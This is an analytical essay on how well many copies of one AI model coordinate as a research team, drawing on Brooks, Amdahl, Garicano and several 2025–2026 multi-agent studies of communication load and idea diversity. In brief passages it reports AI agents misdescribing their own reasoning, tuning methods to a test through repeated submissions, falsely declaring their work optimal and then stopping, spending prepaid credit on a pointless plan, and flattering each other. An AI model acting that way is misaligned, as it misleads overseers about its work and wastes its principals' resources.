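Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue more broadly that AI can turn local know-how into a form that others can use. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because so much of the necessary knowledge is local or hard to put into words. They argue that AI weakens this obstacle by making written records easier to use, extracting unwritten know-how from traces of experts' work (such as transcripts and eye movements), and finding patterns that no person could list.

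Their economic model shows why this matters for small units, such as one shop in a chain. If nobody else can use the local manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, the chain does better when she owns the shop, because she then has more reason to keep learning. Once headquarters can use that knowledge too, the gains from running all the shops together may outweigh the benefit of her owning it.

In the model, the value that a manager adds by learning a little more is v when she works with headquarters and her own shop. It rises to λv if headquarters also controls the other shop, and falls to αv if she works alone. The rule for dividing profits weights her incentive by one sixth for the value she adds with headquarters and by one half for the value she adds alone. A further term is the same whoever owns the shops. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to learn if

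λv/6 > v/6 + αv/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

If she could realize a fifth of the value alone, joint control would have to raise that value by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that headquarters' own incentives also favour central ownership, so meeting the condition is enough to make central ownership better.

By the same reasoning, if know-how could be extracted from the instance that acquired it, there would be less reason to leave decisions to a small group on the spot. But this is a theoretical model, and most of the examples of extracted know-how involve repetitive work. Walmart can learn about local tastes from an enormous number of sales, while a laboratory that has just got a laser to work for the first time has only one success to learn from. Extraction is therefore likely to be hardest at the frontier, where the objection applies.

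### A fresh copy tries to repeat the laser

Suppose that the TEA laser were a new invention, absent from every model's training data. (Today's models may well have been trained on Collins's account of the capacitor lead, so this piece of tacit knowledge is probably already in their weights.) An instance directs a technician, and after forty failures they get a beam. The instance writes down the circuit diagram, the gas mixture and the voltage, and a fresh copy working with another technician tries to repeat the result from these notes.

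The copy knows what inductance is and why arcs form. Its technician follows the diagram and stands the capacitor on the bench, and the gas arcs. The copy knows enough physics to suspect the lead, but it has as much reason to suspect the gas, the electrodes or the power supply, so it opens the first instance's full log.

What the copy finds in the log depends on how the first instance succeeded. If that instance shortened the lead as a test, the log contains the answer. If it moved the capacitor and changed the gas mixture on the same afternoon, the log contains both changes but not which one mattered, so the copy can repeat both and get a beam without knowing why. If the first technician put the capacitor on a bracket to clear some space and told nobody, the log has nothing about the lead. Transferring the whole cache wouldn't help then, because the capacitor's position never entered the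 first instance's context. A photograph of the bench might help, if the copy knew what to look for.

Identical weights would sometimes fill a gap in the log. If the first instance had asked for a short lead out of habit, without mentioning why, the copy would probably ask for one too. People pass on this kind of unrecognized knowledge only when one watches the other. But identical weights can also hide a gap. If the model tends to treat the position of a capacitor as unimportant, the first instance won't mention it and the copy won't ask about it.

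A complete log can also make an experiment look harder than it is. If the first instance had ordered precisely machined electrodes, the copy would see the order in the log and probably pay for the same precision, even though a banister rail would have worked. The first instance's own explanation might not help, since a model can misdescribe how it reached an answer, as Claude did with addition. Someone has to change the details one at a time to find out which ones matter. A hundred copies with a hundred benches could do that much faster than one laboratory if they compared their results.

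## The communication load of large teams: which parts copies would avoid

To compare results, the copies have to write them down and read what the others wrote. In human projects, this kind of work can take up all the effort that extra people add.

### Brooks's two costs of adding people

Frederick Brooks led the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s and drew on that experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975). The book is best known for Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

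Part of the explanation is that each newcomer has to be trained in the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. Suppose ten engineers have four weeks of work left and their manager adds five people. Each newcomer needs three weeks of training, which takes up all of one experienced engineer's time. For those three weeks only five engineers make progress, and they complete 15 of the remaining 40 person-weeks. All fifteen then need another 1.7 weeks to finish, so the project takes 4.7 weeks instead of 4.

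The other part is communication among people who already know the job. If everyone may need to talk to everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. In a lecture on the book, Anderson (2000) contrasts this growth with training, which adds effort at worst in proportion to the number of people.

Suppose everyone on a team keeps up with everyone else, and each colleague takes 1% of a person's week. Ten people would each lose 9% of their time and together do the work of 9.1 people who never talk. Fifty would each lose 49% and do the work of 25.5. A hundred would each lose 99% and do the work of one. Real teams stay well away from that point because most pairs rarely need to talk. The number of pairs is therefore an upper limit on the conversations a team might need.

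The psychologist Ivan Steiner had already called such costs *process losses*. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), he described a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus these losses. Some come from poor coordination and others from weaker motivation, as when people pull less hard on a rope because others are pulling too. A group of copies may have high potential but could still have large losses. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a company that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with AI agents. After he logged off from one conversation, they kept planning an outing that none of them could attend, and stopped only when they had used up $30 of prepaid credit. He later limited each agent's turns in meetings, and they often used those turns to compliment each other.

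### Training that copies can skip

Shared weights remove the need for much of the training that Brooks says new workers require. The technology on his list is mostly in the weights already, unless it is very new. The goals, strategy and plan of work are specific to the project, so a new copy has to get them from somewhere else. Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) makes this point about human newcomers, who need information that only the people already on the project have.

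Briefing a copy still takes less work than briefing a person, because the briefing can leave out whatever the copy already knows from its weights. Once an instance has written it, any number of new copies can read it without interrupting anyone. In the example of the late project, five extra copies could start work as soon as they had read the plan, and no engineer would have to stop for three weeks. But a briefing omits whatever nobody wrote down, like the position of the capacitor in the laser example. It also goes out of date, possibly by the end of the day if a hundred instances are working in parallel.

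The economist Luis Garicano studied a related choice in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). A worker can learn to solve a problem in advance, or wait until it comes up and ask someone who knows. In his model, learning in advance is worth the effort only for common problems, so most workers handle those and pass unusual ones up to specialists.

For general knowledge, copies hardly face this choice, because an extra copy gets all of it without further training. They do face it for each new finding. Suppose a note about the restart script takes up 50 tokens in a copy's context, while asking another instance when a run fails takes 500 tokens for the question, the search and the answer. Reading the note in advance uses fewer tokens if the copy has more than a 10% chance of needing it. (The comparison is a little unfair to notes, since a copy that has never heard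 of the fault may not think to ask.)

### How much would each copy have to read?

Shared weights do least to reduce communication about what other instances learn in their own contexts. Suppose each of n instances posts 500 tokens an hour, a bit less than a page, and reads everything the others post. Each then reads 500(n − 1) tokens an hour. With 100 instances, that is 49,500 tokens an hour, which would fill a million-token context in about 20 hours even if the instance did no work of its own. With 10,000 instances, it is about 5 million tokens an hour, which would fill the same context in 12 minutes.

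Reading posts also costs money. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 of $5 per million new input tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens. At those prices, 100 instances would together pay about $25 an hour to read each other's posts once, and 10,000 would pay about $250,000 an hour. Each instance would also pay the cached price again every time it called the model with the posts still in its context, which would come to about 25 cents per call after ten hours in the group of 100. Cache transfer could save some of the computing, but the posts would take up just as much room in each instance's context.

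A shared board, where each instance posts once for everyone, reduces the writing load but not the reading load. 100 instances need only 100 posts an hour instead of up to 4,950 separate conversations. Unlike a private message, a post also can't leave out what a particular reader already knows.

Selective reading makes the load much smaller, though it still grows in proportion to the group. Suppose every post has a 20-token title, and each instance reads all the titles but opens only one post in 50. In a group of 100, each instance reads 2,970 tokens an hour. In a group of 10,000, it reads about 300,000, so its context fills in a little over three hours instead of 12 minutes.

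Summaries can stop most of that growth. Suppose 10,000 instances form 100 groups of 100. In each group, one instance reads all the group's posts, 50,000 tokens an hour, and writes a 500-token summary. Another instance reads the 100 summaries, also 50,000 tokens an hour, and writes a 500-token overall summary. Every other instance reads only its own group's summary and the overall one.

| What each instance reads | Tokens per hour, 100 instances | Tokens per hour, 10,000 instances | What it can miss |
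|---|---|---|---|
| Every post | 49,500 | 4,999,500 | Nothing, until its context is full |
| All titles and one post in 50 | 2,970 | 299,970 | A useful post with an uninformative title |
| Summaries only | 500 | 1,000 | Whatever the summarizing instances left out |

At 1,000 tokens an hour, a million-token context would last about six weeks. But the overall summary has room for only 25 findings of 20 tokens each. If each of the 10,000 instances makes one finding an hour, the summary would leave out 9,975 of every 10,000 findings. News of the fault in the restart script would probably reach only the group of the instance that found it, unless the last summarizer could tell that other groups use the same script.

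Instances may also miss information that is available to all of them. In a 2026 Google DeepMind run with 100 agents, which Clark describes in *Import AI 472*, one agent's finding spread through the group within 27 minutes, but 62% of the agents never learned of it.

Information can also be lost because no one shares it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which four copies of one model had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while each decisive fact for the right one was known to only one copy. When the copies voted after a discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single copy with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could judge the evidence once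 they had it. Human groups have the same problem. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members with other facts don't mention them or give way to the majority. Identical weights evidently didn't prevent this, although the most capable model did much better.

### When does adding agents help?

A team needs less communication if its members can work on separate parts of a problem. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how much this matters. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

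- *Independent*: agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together.
- *Centralized*: a coordinator assigns work to the other agents and combines their results.
- *Decentralized*: agents discuss the problem with each other.
- *Hybrid*: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also talk among themselves.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, and eight of those models on two more, which made 260 combinations. In the main experiments, every agent in a team was a copy of the same model. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a team had to divide its budget among its members.

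| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team, relative change | Worst kind of team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

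On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied greatly between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could look into news about regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on the business. But in Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. In a team with a coordinator, one agent was assigned to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages about these assignments used up tokens that the team needed for the task.

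Single agents took 7.2 turns on average. Independent teams took 11.4, decentralized teams 26.1, centralized teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, which is nearly as fast as the number of pairs. But they fitted this curve to averages over different kinds of small team, so we can't use it to predict how many turns a hundred copies would need.

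Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust result, and it fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set on the two programming benchmarks, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Their strictest tests confirm that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. The evidence that extra agents help less on such tasks was only suggestive after correction for multiple tests.

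The fixed budget also limits how far the study's results apply to large research projects. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens per trial, less than an instance might use to read one log file. Someone who starts a hundred copies usually wants to use a hundred times as much computing, not divide one small budget among them. The finding that teams of identical models still had high coordination overhead is more useful for judging what copies would avoid.

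Dividing the work has a limit even when communication costs nothing. Suppose a fraction p of a job can be split among s workers and the rest has to be done in order. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the greatest possible speed-up as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of the work can be split, five workers can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and a hundred workers at most 9.2 times. No number of workers can reach 10 times. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, using teams of one to five copies of the same model. Each team had to write twenty small pieces of code, which the researchers assigned to specific copies in advance. When eighteen of the pieces were independent, larger teams were clearly faster. When sixteen depended on each other, extra copies gave almost no benefit. On the mostly independent work,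 teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the theoretical limit, while the shortfall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not statistically significant.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents building web applications to find the best team size. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents. This doesn't show that eight is the best size, because the average per agent tends to fall at first whenever more agents share the same job. Total tokens kept rising, and this part of the study didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications.

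Anthropic's report shows more clearly what goes wrong in larger groups. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game, using a forum and a shared store of code. Agents submitted changes to the game, which then had to be merged into the main version. Larger swarms got a smaller proportion of their changes merged, and the drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet submitted 876 changes and Opus submitted 980, but few were merged, often because the changes conflicted.

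Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. All the games were poor, so a high merge rate is little indication of the quality of the result. The merge rates do show that coordination can improve between versions of a model, which makes any fixed limit on team size doubtful.

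### Two agents build the same feature twice

An instance that had read everything the others posted would still not know what they were about to do. Zhang and colleagues describe a run of CORAL, a system in which agents choose their own experiments and share their results and notes. Four agents were rewriting libexpat, a program for reading XML files, in assembly language, and a test program scored each attempt.

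One agent, which Zhang and colleagues call A, raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42. Agent B took A's version as its new starting point. Both then decided to add the same missing check for duplicate names. A submitted its version and scored 8.74. Two minutes later, B submitted nearly identical code and also scored 8.74. B had read the shared log at the start of its session, before A's submission, and hadn't looked again.

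Both agents noticed the duplication, and both identified the same feature to add next. B posted a note that it was working on this feature so that others wouldn't repeat the work. But A had last checked the notes before B's appeared, so it built the feature too. Both versions scored 9.79. Within 13 minutes, the two agents had each built the same two features, and neither second version improved the best score.

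The shared record showed finished work well but was much less useful for showing what another agent was about to try, and B's explicit claim could only help if A read it in time. A program that gave each feature to the first agent to request it, and refused later requests for it, would have prevented both duplicates. It would have to check every request before work began, which would add a small overhead for each agent even when nobody else wanted the same feature. More general knowledge in the weights wouldn't have helped, because both agents knew how to build the features but neither knew the other's plan.

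The losses of motivation Steiner described also had a rough counterpart in CORAL. In a run on another task, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools. Restarting them didn't help, because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

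### A coordinator that reads so the others don't have to

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix these problems by adding a coordinator, an agent that reads a summary of all the results so far and assigns each worker a different experiment. A worker sees only its task, its own best version and the results of its last attempt. The coordinator and the workers start each session with a fresh context, and the surrounding software keeps the full record. The coordinator used 0.24–0.51% of all tokens in the two runs where the researchers measured this.

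On a task to make a program run in fewer steps on a simulated chip, this system got the program down to an average of 1,112 steps over three runs. When the researchers let every worker read the full record and the others' current versions, the result worsened to 1,336 steps. They ran this variant at full length only once, but the three normal runs had differed very little. In shorter tests from a shared starting point, workers given everything to read also made less progress. So extra information can hurt performance well before it fills a worker's context.

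The assignments mattered too. In three further runs on the libexpat task, the researchers withheld the assignments and let the workers choose. In every run, all three workers added the same feature at the same time. In the first of these runs, the coordinator had proposed three different features.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of workers while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. On the chip task, 15 workers took 14.8 hours and one worker took 98.1, with almost the same final result. That is 6.6 times as fast, less than half the ideal 15-fold speed-up. On four programming projects, the best score came once with one worker, once with three and twice with seven, but never with 15. Most of these results come from single runs, so the differences may be partly luck. Each of the 15 workers also had fewer attempts to improve its own version, so the poorer scores may not be due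 to coordination problems.

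## Why copies tend to have the same ideas

Copies with identical weights are likely to have the same idea, as the three workers in the libexpat runs did when nobody gave them assignments. The software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which together determine how likely the model is to propose each idea. Copies with the same weights and the same prompt have the same probabilities, so an idea that one copy is likely to propose is just as likely to come from each of the others.

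### Counting distinct ideas

Let pₖ be the probability that a single copy proposes idea k. If n copies answer independently, all of them miss the idea with probability (1 − pₖ)ⁿ. Otherwise at least one proposes it, and adding up these chances over all ideas gives the expected number of distinct ideas:

E = Σₖ [1 − (1 − pₖ)ⁿ]

Suppose each copy names one possible cause of the failed training runs, choosing a damaged data file with probability 0.5 and each of fifty other causes with probability 0.01. The probability that at least one of nine copies names the data file is 0.998. The expected number of other causes named is 50 × (1 − 0.99⁹), or 4.32, so nine copies name about 5.3 different causes on average. A hundred copies name about 33.

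| Copies | Different causes named | If all 51 causes were equally likely | Copies that name the data file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 32.7 | 44.0 | 50 |
| 300 | 48.5 | 50.9 | 150 |

After nine copies have answered, the tenth has a 46% chance of naming a new cause. After a hundred, the next copy's chance is 18%. Extra copies help even less with ideas the model rarely has. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of naming the true cause, it takes nearly 700,000 copies to get an even chance that at least one names it.

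The formula covers a single round of independent guesses. Copies doing research also see the results of their experiments, and perhaps each other's, which changes what they propose next.

### Nine automated researchers

Anthropic published a study of this in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each copy worked in its own sandbox, where it could devise methods, train models and submit predictions for a score. The copies posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to shared storage.

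The score is the fraction of the gap between the weak and the strong model that a method closes. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, a method that reaches 75% closes 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best score was 0.23.

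In one condition, each copy received a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. These copies reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. In the other condition, the copies received no directions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that they "quickly settled on similar ideas". They made much less progress, but still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

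Wen and colleagues measured variety by having Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as data filtering, ensembles and self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions). At each step, they calculated the entropy of the families that the active copies were working on. If nine copies work in nine different families, the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If five work on self-training, two on ensembles and two on data filtering, it is 1.44 bits, and if all nine choose self-training, it is zero. The entropy soon fell when the copies had no directions, because they converged on a few families, including self-training, whereas copies given directions stayed spread out.

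Each condition had one team of nine, so we don't know how much the result would vary between teams. The scores also somewhat overstate how good the copies' methods were, because the copies could submit as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test. The best method from the study scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another of the top methods made no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. These problems affect the comparison with the human researchers more than the comparison between the two teams, because both teams worked under the same rules.

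### The weights or the forum?

Both teams had the forum, so the loss of variety could come from the weights, sharing on the forum, or both. All nine copies may have thought of self-training first because they had the same weights, or one copy may have posted a good result with it and the others followed. A team with neither directions nor a forum would have helped separate these explanations.

Another observation from the same project suggests that the similarity comes from the weights. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions, again including self-training, although nobody had posted a successful result to follow. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. In *AutoScientists* (2026), five of six agents also made the same first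 discovery, although they could not see each other's work.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the similarity in agents' ideas to how the agents interact. They collected over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, each written by a group of agents after a discussion. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is 1 for a set of identical proposals and rises towards the number of proposals as they become less alike. Groups told to act as junior researchers with no leader scored 8.08. Groups told to act as experts from different fields scored 4.65, though their proposals were rated slightly higher for quality.

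That is good evidence that how a group is organized matters, but weak evidence of how much the model matters by comparison. Chen and colleagues also found that adding agents did little for variety. When groups grew from three members to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so a group's total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. But every group wrote a single proposal, whatever its size, so there was little reason to expect seven agents to produce more than twice the variety of three.

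If the forum did contribute to the collapse at Anthropic, removing it would have had a cost, because the copies also used it to build on each other's results. During development, Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings:

- A database that the copies could search by keyword.
- A remote store that they could query through a more flexible search tool.
- A full set of the findings, which software copied into every sandbox for the copies to browse.

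The full local set worked best, though this evidence comes from development runs rather than a full-scale comparison. Even with the more flexible tool, the copies mostly typed keywords, whereas browsing led them to useful findings they wouldn't have known to look for. Zhang and colleagues found that workers did worse when they received everything to read, but a copy that browses the full set can ignore most of it.

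### Sameness across answers and models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurements of sameness outside research tasks. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, which were based on real chatbot conversations and had many possible good answers. They turned every answer into a vector and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

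When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same self-help motto word for word, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Choosing tokens with a method meant to increase variety helped only a little, with 61.2% of pairs still above 0.8.

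In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute what these numbers mean. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. But two answers to the same request share a topic and often have a similar length and style, so they will score much higher than that even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues put the typical similarity of such pairs at 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

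Neither study has a usable human comparison. In one of the original examples, models asked for a metaphor about time tend to write that time is a river, but people have long used that metaphor too, going back to Heraclitus.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, while 23 other comparisons each appeared in fewer than seven answers. The data file example had the same pattern of one common answer and many rare ones. Among the answers that offered only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river, so nine of them drawn at random would all be about rivers 23% of the time.

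Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and metaphors are weak evidence about research ideas. Still, the results suggest that the model often already contains alternatives, and that the difficulty is getting copies to choose different ones.

### Eight searchers and sixteen boxes

Sharing information can make each member of a group better informed but make the group less likely to find what it is looking for. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) shows this with a simple model. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize. Eight searchers each receive a clue, which names the right box with probability 0.2 and each wrong box with probability 0.053. They then each open one box at the same time, and the group succeeds if anyone finds the prize.

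If all eight searchers follow their own clues, the group succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83.2%, by the same calculation as for one term of the distinct-ideas formula. If they instead pool their clues and all open the box that the most clues point to, they succeed 38.3% of the time. Each searcher then has nearly twice the chance of being right, but the group opens only one box. It would do better to ignore the clues and open eight different boxes, which succeeds half the time.

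A coordinator who sees all the clues and sends the searchers to the eight most likely boxes raises the success rate to 85.9%. Without a coordinator, splitting the prize among those who find it gives searchers a reason to avoid crowds, but this helps only partly. Under this rule, searchers who know all the clues but have no way to agree on who goes where succeed 59.9% of the time.

With independent clues, the coordinator does only 2.7 percentage points better than searchers who each follow their own clue. The difference is much larger when the clues have a common source, which is the more relevant case for copies. Nakajima models this by giving each searcher the same common clue with probability c and a separate clue otherwise.

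| Chance of repeating the common clue (c) | Separate clues in the group, on average | All open the most likely box | Each follows own clue | Coordinator assigns boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 38.3% | 83.2% | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 27.1% | 65.5% | 76.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 22.1% | 42.3% | 66.4% |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 20.2% | 26.2% | 59.8% |

Nakajima notes that AI agents with the same model, memory or sources may give highly correlated recommendations. If eight copies of a model all suspect the data file first, their agreement may add little evidence beyond the first copy's suspicion.

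In the model, opening a box settles whether it holds the prize. A research idea can fail its first test because of a bug, so having a second copy test it again isn't always a waste. Research may also have several prizes, and people use early results to decide where to look next. The model also assumes that coordination takes no time or effort, unlike in the experiments with agent teams. The paradox weakens as evidence accumulates, because the most likely box is then usually the right one. Once a log shows the restart script resetting the learning rate, there is little point in sending ninety-nine copies to examine other causes of that failure.

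### Should copies talk less?

Nakajima's advice is "Share the evidence. Diversify the actions." Others would limit communication to protect variety. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue for communities of AI agents in partly separate groups. They rely on studies and mathematical models of how human scientists work, in which closely connected groups tend to settle too early on whatever looked good first.

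Their main historical example is the cause of stomach ulcers. A study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers concentrated on stomach acid. A few kept working on bacteria, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo see two further benefits in diverse groups. These groups consider more hypotheses, because a method that leaves one researcher stuck may still work for another. They can also include both cautious members who keep to the evidence and bold ones who pursue unlikely ideas, whereas a single researcher finds it hard to be both.

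The ulcer case fits Nakajima's advice as well. A funder could have paid a few researchers to test bacteria even if all of them had read the 1954 study. That requires someone who can list the alternatives and has the authority to assign them. When nobody knows what the alternatives are, keeping researchers separate may be the only way to find them, because people with different training will go in different directions on their own.

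Copies have the same training, so separating them helps less. In the example of the failed runs, nine isolated copies together name 5.3 different causes on average, and four or five of the copies name the data file. A coordinator with a list of causes could assign each copy a different one. Isolation also keeps copies from using each other's successes. In a test with two workers, *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) found that sharing successful ideas sped up the search and let the weaker worker benefit from the other's improvements, though the test had only three runs of each kind.

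It therefore seems better to have copies share findings and to assign them different work than to keep them apart. The two approaches can also be combined. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a coordinator kept the workers from following each other and from repeating each other's experiments. But a coordinator may run on the same weights as the workers, and so may tend toward the same ideas. Anthropic's researchers supplied the nine starting directions themselves, and the pool of ideas that Claude wrote was skewed.

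### Can different contexts restore variety?

If every copy has its own context, its probabilities differ too. Write pᵢₖ for the probability that copy i proposes idea k. The expected number of distinct ideas is then

E = Σₖ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢₖ)]

For a given average probability of each idea, copies produce the fewest different ideas on average when they all have the same probabilities. Suppose two copies each propose an idea half the time. At least one of them proposes it 75% of the time. If instead one copy always proposes it and the other never does, the average probability is the same but the idea always comes up. Anthropic's starting directions worked roughly this way, by making a different family of methods likely for each copy.

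How similar the copies' ideas are depends a lot on what is in their contexts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to think of what most models would write and then do something else. Among answers whose idea they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest wordings. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ideas, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which was not a statistically significant increase. If all copies receive the same instruction to avoid the obvious idea, many may choose the same second idea.

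Different roles can even reduce variety, as they did in Chen and colleagues' groups of experts. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes another kind of prompt, which instructs an agent to check whether it is following a trend, list up to three assumptions that everyone is relying on, and challenge at least one by experiment. This could bring out assumptions that the model recognizes as such, but it is less likely to help with a mistake that every copy takes for a fact.

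Singer and Garzino Demo distinguish three sources of variety: random choices of tokens, different prompts, and different models with their own training data or design. They argue that one model playing several roles is not enough, because a critic with the same weights has the same gaps in its knowledge. But they also say prompts alone can give a group many of the benefits of diversity. Both can be true if prompts help copies use more of what they already know, but knowledge missing from the weights has to come from outside.

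Using a mix of models to bring in new ideas may help less than one would hope. Jiang and colleagues found that different models gave similar answers, perhaps because developers train on similar data. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that adding agents brought diminishing returns in mixed groups as well as in groups of one model. It also found that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably improved results, so a group's mistakes can become more varied without improving its results.

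Even copies that take different routes can make the same mistake. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), sixteen agents, apparently all Claude Opus 5, searched for new materials in separate workspaces. All of them relied on the same incomplete database entry, and their agreement increased confidence in the resulting error as well as in the sound results. The mistake came from the data, not the weights, so a different model using the same database might have made it too. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends drawing reviewers from different model families where possible and recording each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others'. To catch an error like this one, at least one reviewer would also need a different source of data.

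New evidence can change a copy's ideas more than a new prompt can. A test result or an unusual file can make one copy likely to have an idea that the weights alone made very unlikely. All hundred copies may have been unlikely to suspect the fault in the restart script until one of them opened the right log.

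## Experiments that let copies share findings or keep them apart

If one copy finds something useful, telling the others should save them work, unless they were about to find it themselves or the finding leads them all to pursue the same idea. Researchers can test whether sharing helps overall by giving several copies the same problem, with and without access to each other's results. *AutoScientists*, by three researchers at Harvard, reports the most detailed comparison of this kind.

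### Nine agents improve a five-minute training run

The agents had to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip. In each experiment, they changed the program, ran it and measured how well the resulting model predicted text it had not seen. The score, *validation bits per byte*, is the average message length from the four-fault example, applied to ordinary text. A four-letter word normally occupies four bytes, so if the model gives it a probability of 1/16, it takes 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Lower scores are better, and the original program scored 0.998.

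The full system has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six run experiments, and three analysts study the results and propose what to try next. All of them build on the best program so far. They can read a log of every experiment, including failed ones, and they criticize each other's proposals on a forum before anyone tests them. They also divide themselves into teams and can reorganize when progress stops.

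With all this in place, the agents reached 0.9777. When they still had the shared records but could not comment on each other's work, they reached 0.9814. When six agents worked in isolation, each seeing only its own results, the best program scored 0.9833.

Five of the six isolated agents made the same improvement within their first two experiments. They halved the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights. The model then updates its weights almost twice as many times in five minutes while reading about as much text. In the full team's run, one agent made this change and the others built on it. The change accounted for about half of that run's total improvement.

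The researchers estimate that the isolated agents used about a third of their budget on duplicate experiments that a shared record would have prevented. The five identical discoveries account for at most 10 of the 50 experiments, so the estimate presumably includes later repeats.

After this first step, the isolated agents that made further progress took different routes, and the group could not combine the improvements in their programs. A change that helps one program may harm another. In the full team's run, for example, raising the size setting for one part of each layer from 4 to 5 made the model worse. In a different run, where the agents had already made other changes, raising it to 5 and then 6 made the model better. An agent that read only "5 is better than 4" couldn't tell whether this applied to its own program.

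Common weights help to explain the shared first step, and separate contexts help to explain the incompatible programs that followed.

The starting program could also explain the shared discovery. Training lasts only five minutes, so any competent engineer might see that the program updates the weights too few times. The agents that shared records without discussion found the same change, and it gave them their largest single gain.

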